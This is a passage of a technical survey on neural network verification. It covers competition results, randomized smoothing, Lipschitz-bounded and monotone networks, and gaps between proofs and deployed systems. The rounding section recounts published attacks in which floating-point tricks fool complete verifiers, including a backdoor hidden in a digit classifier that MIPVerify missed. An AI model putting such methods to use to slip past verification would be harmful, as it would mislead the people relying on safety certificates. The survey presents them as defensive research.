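The 2017 proof that this problem is NP-complete uses the fact that a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With true written as 1 and false as 0, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such ReLU per clause gives $V$, the number of clauses that fail.

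The network must also exclude fractions, since its inputs can be anything between 0 and 1. The expression $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Summing it over the variables gives a second output, $D$. An input with $V\le 0$ and $D\le 0$ is exactly a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether such an input exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody knows how to do that, and most computer scientists believe it is impossible. Problems at least as hard as 3-SAT are called NP-hard.

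NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so a particular network can still be easy to verify. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools gave the right answer on all of them, although trying every assignment of 100 variables would take about $10^{30}$ attempts.

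### Choosing a method

In practice, verifiers combine these methods and start with those that take the least computation. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds without splitting, and begins branch-and-bound only if both fail. In the paper's tests on six image classifiers, the tool's standard version settled 617 of 1,072 problems, and 411 of these were proofs that needed branch-and-bound.

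Intervals work well for very small input regions, networks trained for tight intervals, and training, which must recompute the bounds many times. Linear relaxation works well for quickly checking many properties at once. Branch-and-bound is worth the extra computation when a particular property matters and the relaxed bound just misses the threshold. Splitting the inputs works best when there are few of them. PyRAT's developers split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

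### The 2025 competition

The 2025 competition report shows most clearly how these methods perform. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using cloud computers that cost the same to rent. A benchmark counted as regular if at least half of the participants voted for it. Each problem had its own time limit, and the limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours.

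As in 2026, a wrong verdict lost 15 times as many points as a correct one gained. An "unknown" or a timeout scored zero, and there was no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the organisers set the best tool's total to 100 and scaled the others accordingly, so the highest possible score in the regular track was 1,600. If two tools gave conflicting verdicts, the one that reported a violation had to produce a counterexample that worked. The organisers calculated the scores twice, first requiring the counterexample to violate the property exactly on their machine, then allowing a rounding error of one millionth.

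| Tool | Score, exact check | Score, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds combined with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The table below gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

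| Benchmark | Parameters | Network inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60–262 thousand | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Power flow (ml4acopf) | 4–680 thousand | 22–402 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
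| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each, although Reluplex had taken days on some of them. A tool settles a problem by either proving the property or refuting it. More than a third of the properties that Collins Aerospace proposed for its own aircraft-part networks were false. Across the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082.

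Results on the CIFAR-100 benchmark show why a verdict needs a sound bound. NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200 and ranked first under the exact check. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 of the same 200 properties, so at least 19 received opposite verdicts from the two tools. With the tolerance, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's verdicts as wrong, and its score fell from 100 to 0. NNV's developers had added a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the high number of proofs.

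SobolBox, which infers output ranges from samples, did worse on a set of 1,080 problems about small sentence classifiers. It labeled 795 of the properties as true, but α,β-CROWN proved 433 and refuted the other 647. If α,β-CROWN's results are correct, at least 362 of the 795 properties are false.

### When a larger network is easier

VGG-16 has almost two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 problem and left 75 of the 200 transformer problems open. This is partly because some of the VGG-16 problems alter only a single pixel, though others alter all 150,528 input values. When few inputs change, most neurons keep almost the same value, so most ReLUs are known to be on or off from the start. In the toy network, fixing $x_2=0$ and letting $x_1$ vary between 0.5 and 1 keeps both ReLUs on. Intervals then give the exact range, [1, 2], so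 no splitting is needed.

The effect is much larger in VGG-16, whose first layer computes each value from a three-by-three patch of pixels. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of that layer's roughly 3.2 million values. Later layers spread the change more widely, but by then it is often too weak to switch many ReLUs.

The transformer problems allow all 3,072 input values to change. A transformer's attention mechanism also multiplies computed values by one another and passes the results through exponentials, and both operations are harder to bound than a ReLU. Splitting a ReLU leaves two straight lines, but each piece of a split exponential is still a curve, so further splitting reduces the error without removing it.

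The selection of problems also affects the success rates. The transformer benchmark excludes images on which a simple attack succeeded and those that a basic CROWN-like method could easily verify. The remaining 200 problems are hard by design, so a success rate of 62.5 per cent is a poor guide to performance on ordinary images. The VGG-16 benchmark had only 18 problems, so a verifier could spend up to 20 minutes on each on average, compared with 100 seconds for a transformer problem. Since these 18 include very small changes, the perfect result is weak evidence that a verifier can handle changes to a whole photograph.

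### Progress in 2026

The next competition took place in Lisbon in July 2026 with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and report that α,β-CROWN again came first, followed by Stony Brook's Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, in that order. Vibecheck combines existing techniques, including methods related to interval bounds but more precise, α-CROWN-style slope tuning, and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The extended track also included 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks, written in the new version of the specification format. The largest network in the report's overview is VGG-16, as in 2025.

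SuperSimple, which Kaulen built as a baseline, came ninth. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if they fail, without using branch-and-bound. It still finished ahead of ACT and nnenum, which do use it. This comparison somewhat overstates SuperSimple's relative performance, because the total score is summed over benchmarks and SuperSimple entered all of them, while the other two entered fewer than half.

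Researchers are also improving the choice of which ReLU to split. A bad choice near the start is expensive because the verifier repeats the wasted work in every case below it. Davis and colleagues test a method called lookahead, which tries out several candidate splits before committing to one. In one version, the verifier counts how many other ReLUs become decided in each half. If the counts are $a$ and $b$, the candidate's score is

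$$\frac{ab}{a+b+1}.$$

A split that decides five ReLUs in each half scores about 2.3, while one that decides nine in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to finish both halves. The trial goes two splits deep, and the verifier uses it only near the start of the search because each trial takes time. Lookahead increased the total time on one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but cut it from 538 to 66 seconds on a hard one.

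The abstract's figure of up to 57 per cent more solved problems comes from a single benchmark in the verifier Marabou, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. On Marabou's handwritten-digit benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 3 to a gain of 11 out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, which already used a one-step version of lookahead, proofs that needed branch-and-bound became 15 to 24 per cent faster on average. The total number of solved problems there rose only from 617 to 619, so the improvement mostly saved time on problems the verifier could already solve.

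### How far this is from a language model

Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than seven thousand times as many as VGG-16. It has about 14 million times as many as the competition's transformers, which are a more relevant comparison because language models are also transformers. To make verification feasible, that benchmark used models with only two or three layers and a simpler substitute for one standard component.

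However, the VGG-16 results show that parameter count is a poor measure of how difficult a proof is. A proof about a very small change inside a large language model may be easier than a proof about every possible prompt to a small one. Text also has no obvious equivalent of changing each pixel by 1/255, because replacing a word means jumping from one list of numbers to another. A model runs hundreds of times to produce an answer, so bounding the probabilities in one run still leaves a number of possible continuations that grows exponentially with the answer's length.

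Faster verifiers and larger computers could reduce some of these difficulties, but they would not supply the missing output condition for harmlessness.

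## Proving the property by sampling or by design

One alternative to calculating bounds through a finished network is to treat it as a black box and certify the majority vote of its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. Another is to build or train the network so that the proof is short.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and turn it into a new one, the smoothed classifier $g$. It returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when random noise is added to the input:

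$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The noise in each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ gives the most likely label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within the Euclidean distance

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

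where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For example, take $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, so that $p_B$ is at most 0.01. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is $0.5\times2.326$, or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Since the proof treats $f$ as a black box, it has to assume the worst case, in which the move reduces A's probability the most. In that case, the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, with A on the near side and B on the far side. Since A had probability $p_A$ before the move, the boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so a shorter move cannot change the majority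 label. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the label probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius, because a base classifier with this flat boundary would be a counterexample.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, not to the base network $f$. Suppose we smooth the toy network's alarm with $\sigma=0.5$, using the same formulas for noisy inputs that fall outside the square. At the origin, about 78.8 per cent of noisy copies leave the alarm silent, so the certified radius is 0.40, while the original alarm is robust to 0.5. At (0.45, 0.45), the original output is 0.9 and the alarm is silent, but most noisy copies set it off, so the smoothed alarm sounds. If a developer certifies $g$ but deploys $f$ to save time, the certificate does not cover the deployed system.

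### What sampling costs

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely label, then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on its probability. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. It has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a false certificate.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ samples agree, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error probability. For $\alpha=0.001$ this gives the following limits.

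| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.35\sigma$ |

With $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 samples, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9, even if the base classifier gives the same answer to every possible input.

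Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12 per cent of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions just inside the certified radius by moving the input to where the vote is nearly tied.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that even a 0.1 per cent rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The second claim seems overstated. Cutting the error probability to one in a million lowers the limit for 100,000 unanimous samples only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$, and doubling the samples restores it. The amount of computation that sampling requires is a more serious problem, and Hu and colleagues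 note that it has confined most tests to 1,000 images or fewer.

A stable label can still be wrong, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an image can receive a certificate even after an attacker has altered it.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) stresses that the noise need not be Gaussian. Smoothing for text can delete or replace words instead.

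### Layers with a bounded norm

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if $p(x)$ is the smoothed probability of a label, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz bound of $1/\sigma$, whatever the base classifier is. A designer can instead build a Lipschitz bound into the network itself, which makes sampling unnecessary.

The method works because Lipschitz bounds multiply. If one layer stretches a change in its input by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch it by at most $L_1L_2$. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the smallest bound is the matrix's spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch any vector. The toy network's first layer turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$, which makes every vector $\sqrt2$ times as long. The ReLUs never stretch a change, and the final addition stretches it by at most $\sqrt2$. The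 product, $\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=2$, equals the network's smallest Lipschitz bound.

The product is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about a million.

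Designers avoid this by keeping every layer's constant at or below 1, preferably with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. In two dimensions, a rotation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos t&-\sin t\\ \sin t&\cos t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer preserves length for any angle $t$ chosen in training. Similar formulas exist for larger matrices. Brau and colleagues also describe two other approaches. One penalises departures from orthogonality during training, which satisfies the constraint only approximately. The other keeps the matrices orthogonal at every training step. Hu and colleagues use this second approach for LipNeXt, a family of image classifiers with up to two billion parameters.

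Once $L$ is known, a single run of the network gives a certificate. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because the winning score can fall while the runner-up's score rises. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small photograph. The first, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but an input change of length 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. The second has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and a certified radius of 0.24.

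A small $L$ does not by itself enlarge the certified radius. Halving the toy network's output lowers its Lipschitz bound from 2 to 1, but the alarm threshold must also fall from 1 to 0.5, so the certified radius at the origin is still 0.5. The network also needs wide margins, so designers usually train it with a loss that penalises any image whose margin is too small for the intended radius.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

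Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. The table compares LipNeXt with the smoothed classifiers from 2019. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Classifier | Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
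| Same network | CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| Same network | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.25$ | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.5$ | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=1$ | ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

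These radii are small. A Euclidean distance of 1 allows one colour value to change from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by one step gives a distance of about 55/255. The smallest radius in the table therefore does not cover the box from the vision-transformer benchmark, although a radius of 72/255 does.

Both methods lose ordinary accuracy to get a larger radius. Raising the noise from 0.25 to 1 lowers the smoothed classifier's accuracy by 23 percentage points, and training LipNeXt for radius 1 lowers its accuracy by 16. At radius 1, the smoothed classifier from 2019 certifies about 15 percentage points more of the ImageNet photographs than LipNeXt, although LipNeXt's certificates are free of sampling error. The smoothing figure comes from only 500 images, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.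 The figure may understate what smoothing can now do, since Hu and colleagues mention that later work gets better results by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classifying.

The CIFAR-10 figures also depend on extra training images produced by a diffusion model. Without these, a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters has an ordinary accuracy of 85.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 73.2 per cent at the smallest radius. Brau and colleagues report that, in one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, doubling the training set added only about 5 per cent to certified accuracy.

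### Training on calculated bounds

Certified training keeps a more ordinary network but trains it to be easy to verify. The idea comes from robust optimization, which Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, describe as looking for the solution with the best worst case. For a network with weights $\theta$ and training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, this means choosing $\theta$ to minimise

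$$\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert x'-x_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{loss}(\theta,x',y_i).$$

The maximum loss over the region is too hard to compute exactly. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which may be lower than the true maximum and so gives no guarantee. Certified training replaces it with a calculated upper bound, for example from interval bound propagation. The true loss can't exceed that bound anywhere in the region.

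Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. For the toy network on a box of ±0.3 around the origin, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $4\times0.3=1.2$ on the output. This is too high to prove that the alarm stays silent, although the true maximum is 0.6. Training could fix this by shrinking the first layer's weights by a fifth, which lowers the bound to 0.96. But the output at (0.6, 0) also falls from 1.2 to 0.96, and the alarm no longer sounds there. If that alarm was correct, the network has lost accuracy, even though the property was already true before the change.

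Something similar happens in real networks. Cohen and colleagues compared a small image classifier trained on bounds from a convex relaxation with a smoothed network of the same type. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed the difference to the convex-relaxation training, which its inventors had reported often drives many of the weights to zero.

### Monotone networks

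Monotonicity can also be part of the design. In the toy network, $x_1$ enters both ReLUs with weight 1, and both ReLUs enter the output with weight 1. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so raising $x_1$ cannot lower the network's output. The proof relies on the signs of the weights and needs no bounds. To build a network that is monotone in a chosen input, the designer requires every weight on the paths from that input to the output to be zero or positive. One simple way is to train a number $w$ and use $w^2$ as the weight.

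The property then holds over all inputs, not only around recorded readings as in the Collins Aerospace benchmark. But the sign rule also excludes many monotone functions. With ReLUs, the output can only bend upwards as the chosen input rises, so the network cannot represent an effect that levels off. Designers who need such an effect have to use a different non-linear function.

A lattice avoids that restriction. It is a grid of learned values with interpolation between them. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the smallest lattice stores a value $v$ at each corner of the square:

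$$y=(1-x_1)(1-x_2)v_{00}+x_1(1-x_2)v_{10}+(1-x_1)x_2v_{01}+x_1x_2v_{11}.$$

The two inequalities $v_{10}\ge v_{00}$ and $v_{11}\ge v_{01}$ guarantee that the output never falls as $x_1$ rises anywhere in the square. Extra grid points allow the output to level off. A single lattice with 20 inputs needs more than a million corners, so designers combine many small lattices with a few inputs each.

The effect on accuracy depends on whether the assumption is right. If wear does increase with vibration, a monotone network loses little accuracy and cannot learn a false dip from noisy data. If the assumption is wrong, the network has to make errors to satisfy it.

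### Lipschitz bounds for transformers

A standard attention layer has no Lipschitz bound over unbounded inputs because it multiplies quantities computed from the input by one another. The function $x^2$ also has no such bound, since its slope grows without limit. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) excludes attention-based networks from its experiments for this reason.

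In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues changed the architecture to make a bound possible. They rescaled the attention scores, removed the usual normalisation steps, and replaced the sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average of the two. They also limited the norm of the weight matrices after every training step. Their larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text.

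| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (ordinary model) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

With a bound of 10, the model is little more than half as accurate as the ordinary model. Its average loss is 5.047, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.6 per cent for the correct token, compared with 3.8 per cent for the ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy took four times as much text and a bound of $10^{264}$.

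That bound is true but useless. Even if the winning token leads by 1,000 points, which is generous, dividing by $10^{264}$ gives a certified radius of about $10^{-261}$. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, two different numbers near 1 are at least $10^{-16}$ apart, so the certified region around a typical input contains no other input that the computer could represent, and the certificate proves only that the same input gives the same output.

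The network's true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the model with the enormous bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take this to suggest that the model operates far from the worst case. But the measurement cannot replace the bound, because it covers only one batch and a certificate must cover every input. They mention tighter ways to calculate the bound as future work.

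Small bounds work on smaller tasks. A transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional image classifiers.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what access the user has to the network and how much computing is available for each input.

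| Method | Access to weights | Retraining | Work per certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on a finished network | needed | no | under a second to many hours | certain, for one input region |
| Randomized smoothing | not needed | usually, on noisy inputs | about 100,000 runs | holds with a stated probability, for the majority vote |
| Lipschitz-bounded layers | needed | yes | one run | certain, with a radius for each input |
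| Certified training with intervals | needed | yes | about two runs | certain, where the bounds are tight enough |
| Monotone design | needed | yes | none | certain, for all inputs |

For a small, already trained controller such as ACAS Xu, branch-and-bound is the natural choice because it can determine whether the exact property holds without changing the network. Monotone design suits a new network whose inputs have known effects. For robustness of image classifiers under Euclidean distance, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders. Cullen and colleagues note that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii. A system that must certify each camera frame as it arrives has no time for smoothing's 100,000 runs and would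 need the Lipschitz network, even if it certifies a smaller radius.

Someone who can only query a model has to use smoothing. It works for a network of any size, but each certificate takes 100,000 runs, so certification takes a huge amount of compute if a single run already takes a lot.

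## Checking that the proof covers the system in use

The proofs described so far are about a mathematical function. The system in use is a program that approximates that function on a particular processor, runs inside other software, and is usually run many times in a row. A correct proof about the function does not rule out faults that come from the approximation, the processor, the surrounding software or the repeated use.

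### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but computers store a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. In the common 64-bit format, one rounding changes a number by at most about one part in $10^{16}$, but the order of operations can completely change a result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of $10^{20}+2020-10^{20}$. Calculating from left to right gives 0, because rounding removes the 2020 when it is added to $10^{20}$, while doing the subtraction first gives 2020. A neural network adds up long lists of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders.

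Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find images that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had wrongly declared safe. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its label. Then they had the verifier find the altered image that came closest to a wrong label, and made tiny random changes to its pixels to try to make the running network misclassify it. They tried 64 images on each of five standard implementations of the same calculations and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. A fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these.

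The one-in-four rate of false certificates applies to images deliberately dimmed to the edge of what the verifier could prove, not to certificates in general. Rounding will rarely matter if the winning score leads by a wide margin everywhere in the region, but an attacker who controls the input can search for one near that edge. Looser verifiers have some accidental protection because they need a wider margin to certify an image. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard still fooled CROWN when they could also choose the network's weights.

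Zombori and colleagues also assumed an attacker who supplies the network. In their design, one neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it and adds 1. The running network does this in the right order and gets 1, but the verifier's solver loses the 1. MIPVerify therefore reported that all inputs get the same label, although some get the other one. It made this mistake in all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three solvers. A weight as large as $2^{54}$ is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 50 layers, where the weights average about 2. The verifier still gave the wrong result in nearly every case. They then used the mechanism to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, and the verifier missed it completely. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

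In that attack the rounding error is in the verifier, and a verifier that always rounds its bounds outwards would avoid it. Such a verifier can still certify a network that misbehaves only on certain machines. Suppose a neuron calculates

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-10^{20}-1+10^{20}+1).$$

The exact answer is 0, which a machine also gets if it adds the two large numbers first. A machine that adds from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic gets 1. A malicious designer could use the 1 to swap two labels. The proof about the exact network would still be correct, but the labels would be wrong on every machine that adds from left to right.

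One remedy is to include the rounding in the bounds, as PyRAT's developers say their tool does. But Jia and Rinard point out that such bounds depend on how the deployed program calculates, so changing to a faster method or a lower precision can invalidate them. They suggest documenting which implementations a tool's results cover. Another remedy is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that the verifier and the deployed network can calculate exactly the same values.

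### The code around the network

The verifier usually reads a copy of the network translated into a format called ONNX. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation described convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, in a single sentence. A working group has started on a stricter version for safety-related systems.

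Other code converts measurements into the network's inputs and the network's outputs into commands. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) divides a proof about the whole program into three steps. The first proves a property of the network. The second shows that the network and its conversion code together have the corresponding property in physical units, and the third shows that this makes the whole program safe.

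Her example is a car that closes on another at speed $v$. If the car brakes at a rate of at least $B$, it needs a gap of more than $v^2/(2B)$ to avoid a collision. Suppose $B$ is 4 metres per second squared and a network output of −1 stands for braking at 8. The verifier has to prove that the output is at most −0.5, which stands for braking at 4 or more. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car needs a gap of more than 50 metres. If the deployed code multiplies the output by 6 instead of 8, an output of −0.5 brakes the car at only 3, and the car needs about 67 metres. With a gap of 60 metres it would crash, although the proof about the network is correct.

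### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. The verification competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool gains on average from reporting a verdict only if that verdict is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right. But under the rules Kaulen and colleagues describe, a false proof still earns 10 points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

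SoundnessBench exposes such false proofs on its problems with planted counterexamples, but a verifier that passes may still be unsound because a bug may appear only on other kinds of network.

A proof certificate gives stronger evidence. It is a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program, the checker, can go through line by line. Take the claim that the toy network's output never reaches 2.1 on its square. If both ReLUs are on, a counterexample would have to satisfy

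$$y=2x_1,\qquad x_1\le1,\qquad y\ge2.1.$$

Doubling the second condition and combining it with the other two gives $2.1\le2$, which is false. The certificate for this case only has to list the multipliers, and the checker does the arithmetic. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution. The full certificate has one list for each case in the branch-and-bound search, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

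Komendantskaya describes two programs for checking the proofs produced by the verifier Marabou. The first was an ordinary C++ program that could contain bugs and rounding errors. The later one uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct. This removes the need to trust Marabou, but the checked proof still assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

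### ACAS Xu over a whole encounter

The ACAS Xu properties from 2017 concern one advisory at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft actually avoid each other. They count a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Their method works backwards from these states:

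1. Divide the unsafe states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, rounded to a grid, and keep only the states where they would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If every path backwards runs out of earlier states, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a path reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, a complete encounter ends in a near-collision. That encounter may be a product of the rounding, so Bak and Tran then use a finer grid and look for an encounter that also ends in a near-collision without rounding. Rounding leaves only a finite number of inputs to test, so the method can run the networks on them instead of bounding the networks' outputs.

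They found such encounters for the original networks. Their assumptions favoured the system: the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately. So bad sensors or slow pilots can't explain the failures. They could prove the rounded system safe with stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed. The result applies to an early prototype and does not show that the original lookup table is unsafe.

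The single-decision properties did not rule out these near-collisions because each one restricts the advisory in only some situations, and none describes how the aircraft moves afterwards. In the head-on case, a strong turn takes about 4.4 seconds to move the aircraft 500 feet sideways. The two aircraft close about 8,500 feet in that time, so the turn has to begin at roughly that distance, far outside the property's range of 1,500 to 1,800 feet.

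### Reachable sets and Lyapunov functions

Most tools for verifying whole control loops work forwards from a set of possible starting states. They bound the commands the network can give in those states, then use the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives a reachable set for each time step, and the system is safe over those steps if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

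Small errors in the bounds build up because each step starts from the previous set. Consider a controller that moves a cart towards position 0:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+u(x_k),\qquad u(x)=0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The cart's distance from 0 halves at every step. If the cart starts between −1 and 1, intervals give a range of ±0.5 for $u$, so their bound on the next position is ±1.5. Linear relaxation with slopes of one half gives ±0.75. After ten steps, the cart is at most about 0.001 from 0, while linear relaxation gives a bound of 0.056 and intervals give 58.

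A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps, but a Lyapunov function can cover all of them. It is a function $V$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ V(x+u(x))<V(x)\quad\text{for } x\ne0.$$

For the cart, $V(x)=|x|$ works because the distance from 0 halves at each step, so the cart never leaves the region between −1 and 1 and keeps getting closer to 0. Since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, we can build $V$, the controller and the motion into a single larger network and give it to an ordinary verifier. Kaulen and colleagues report that, according to the developers of α,β-CROWN, a new technique cut the running time on problems of this kind by more than half.

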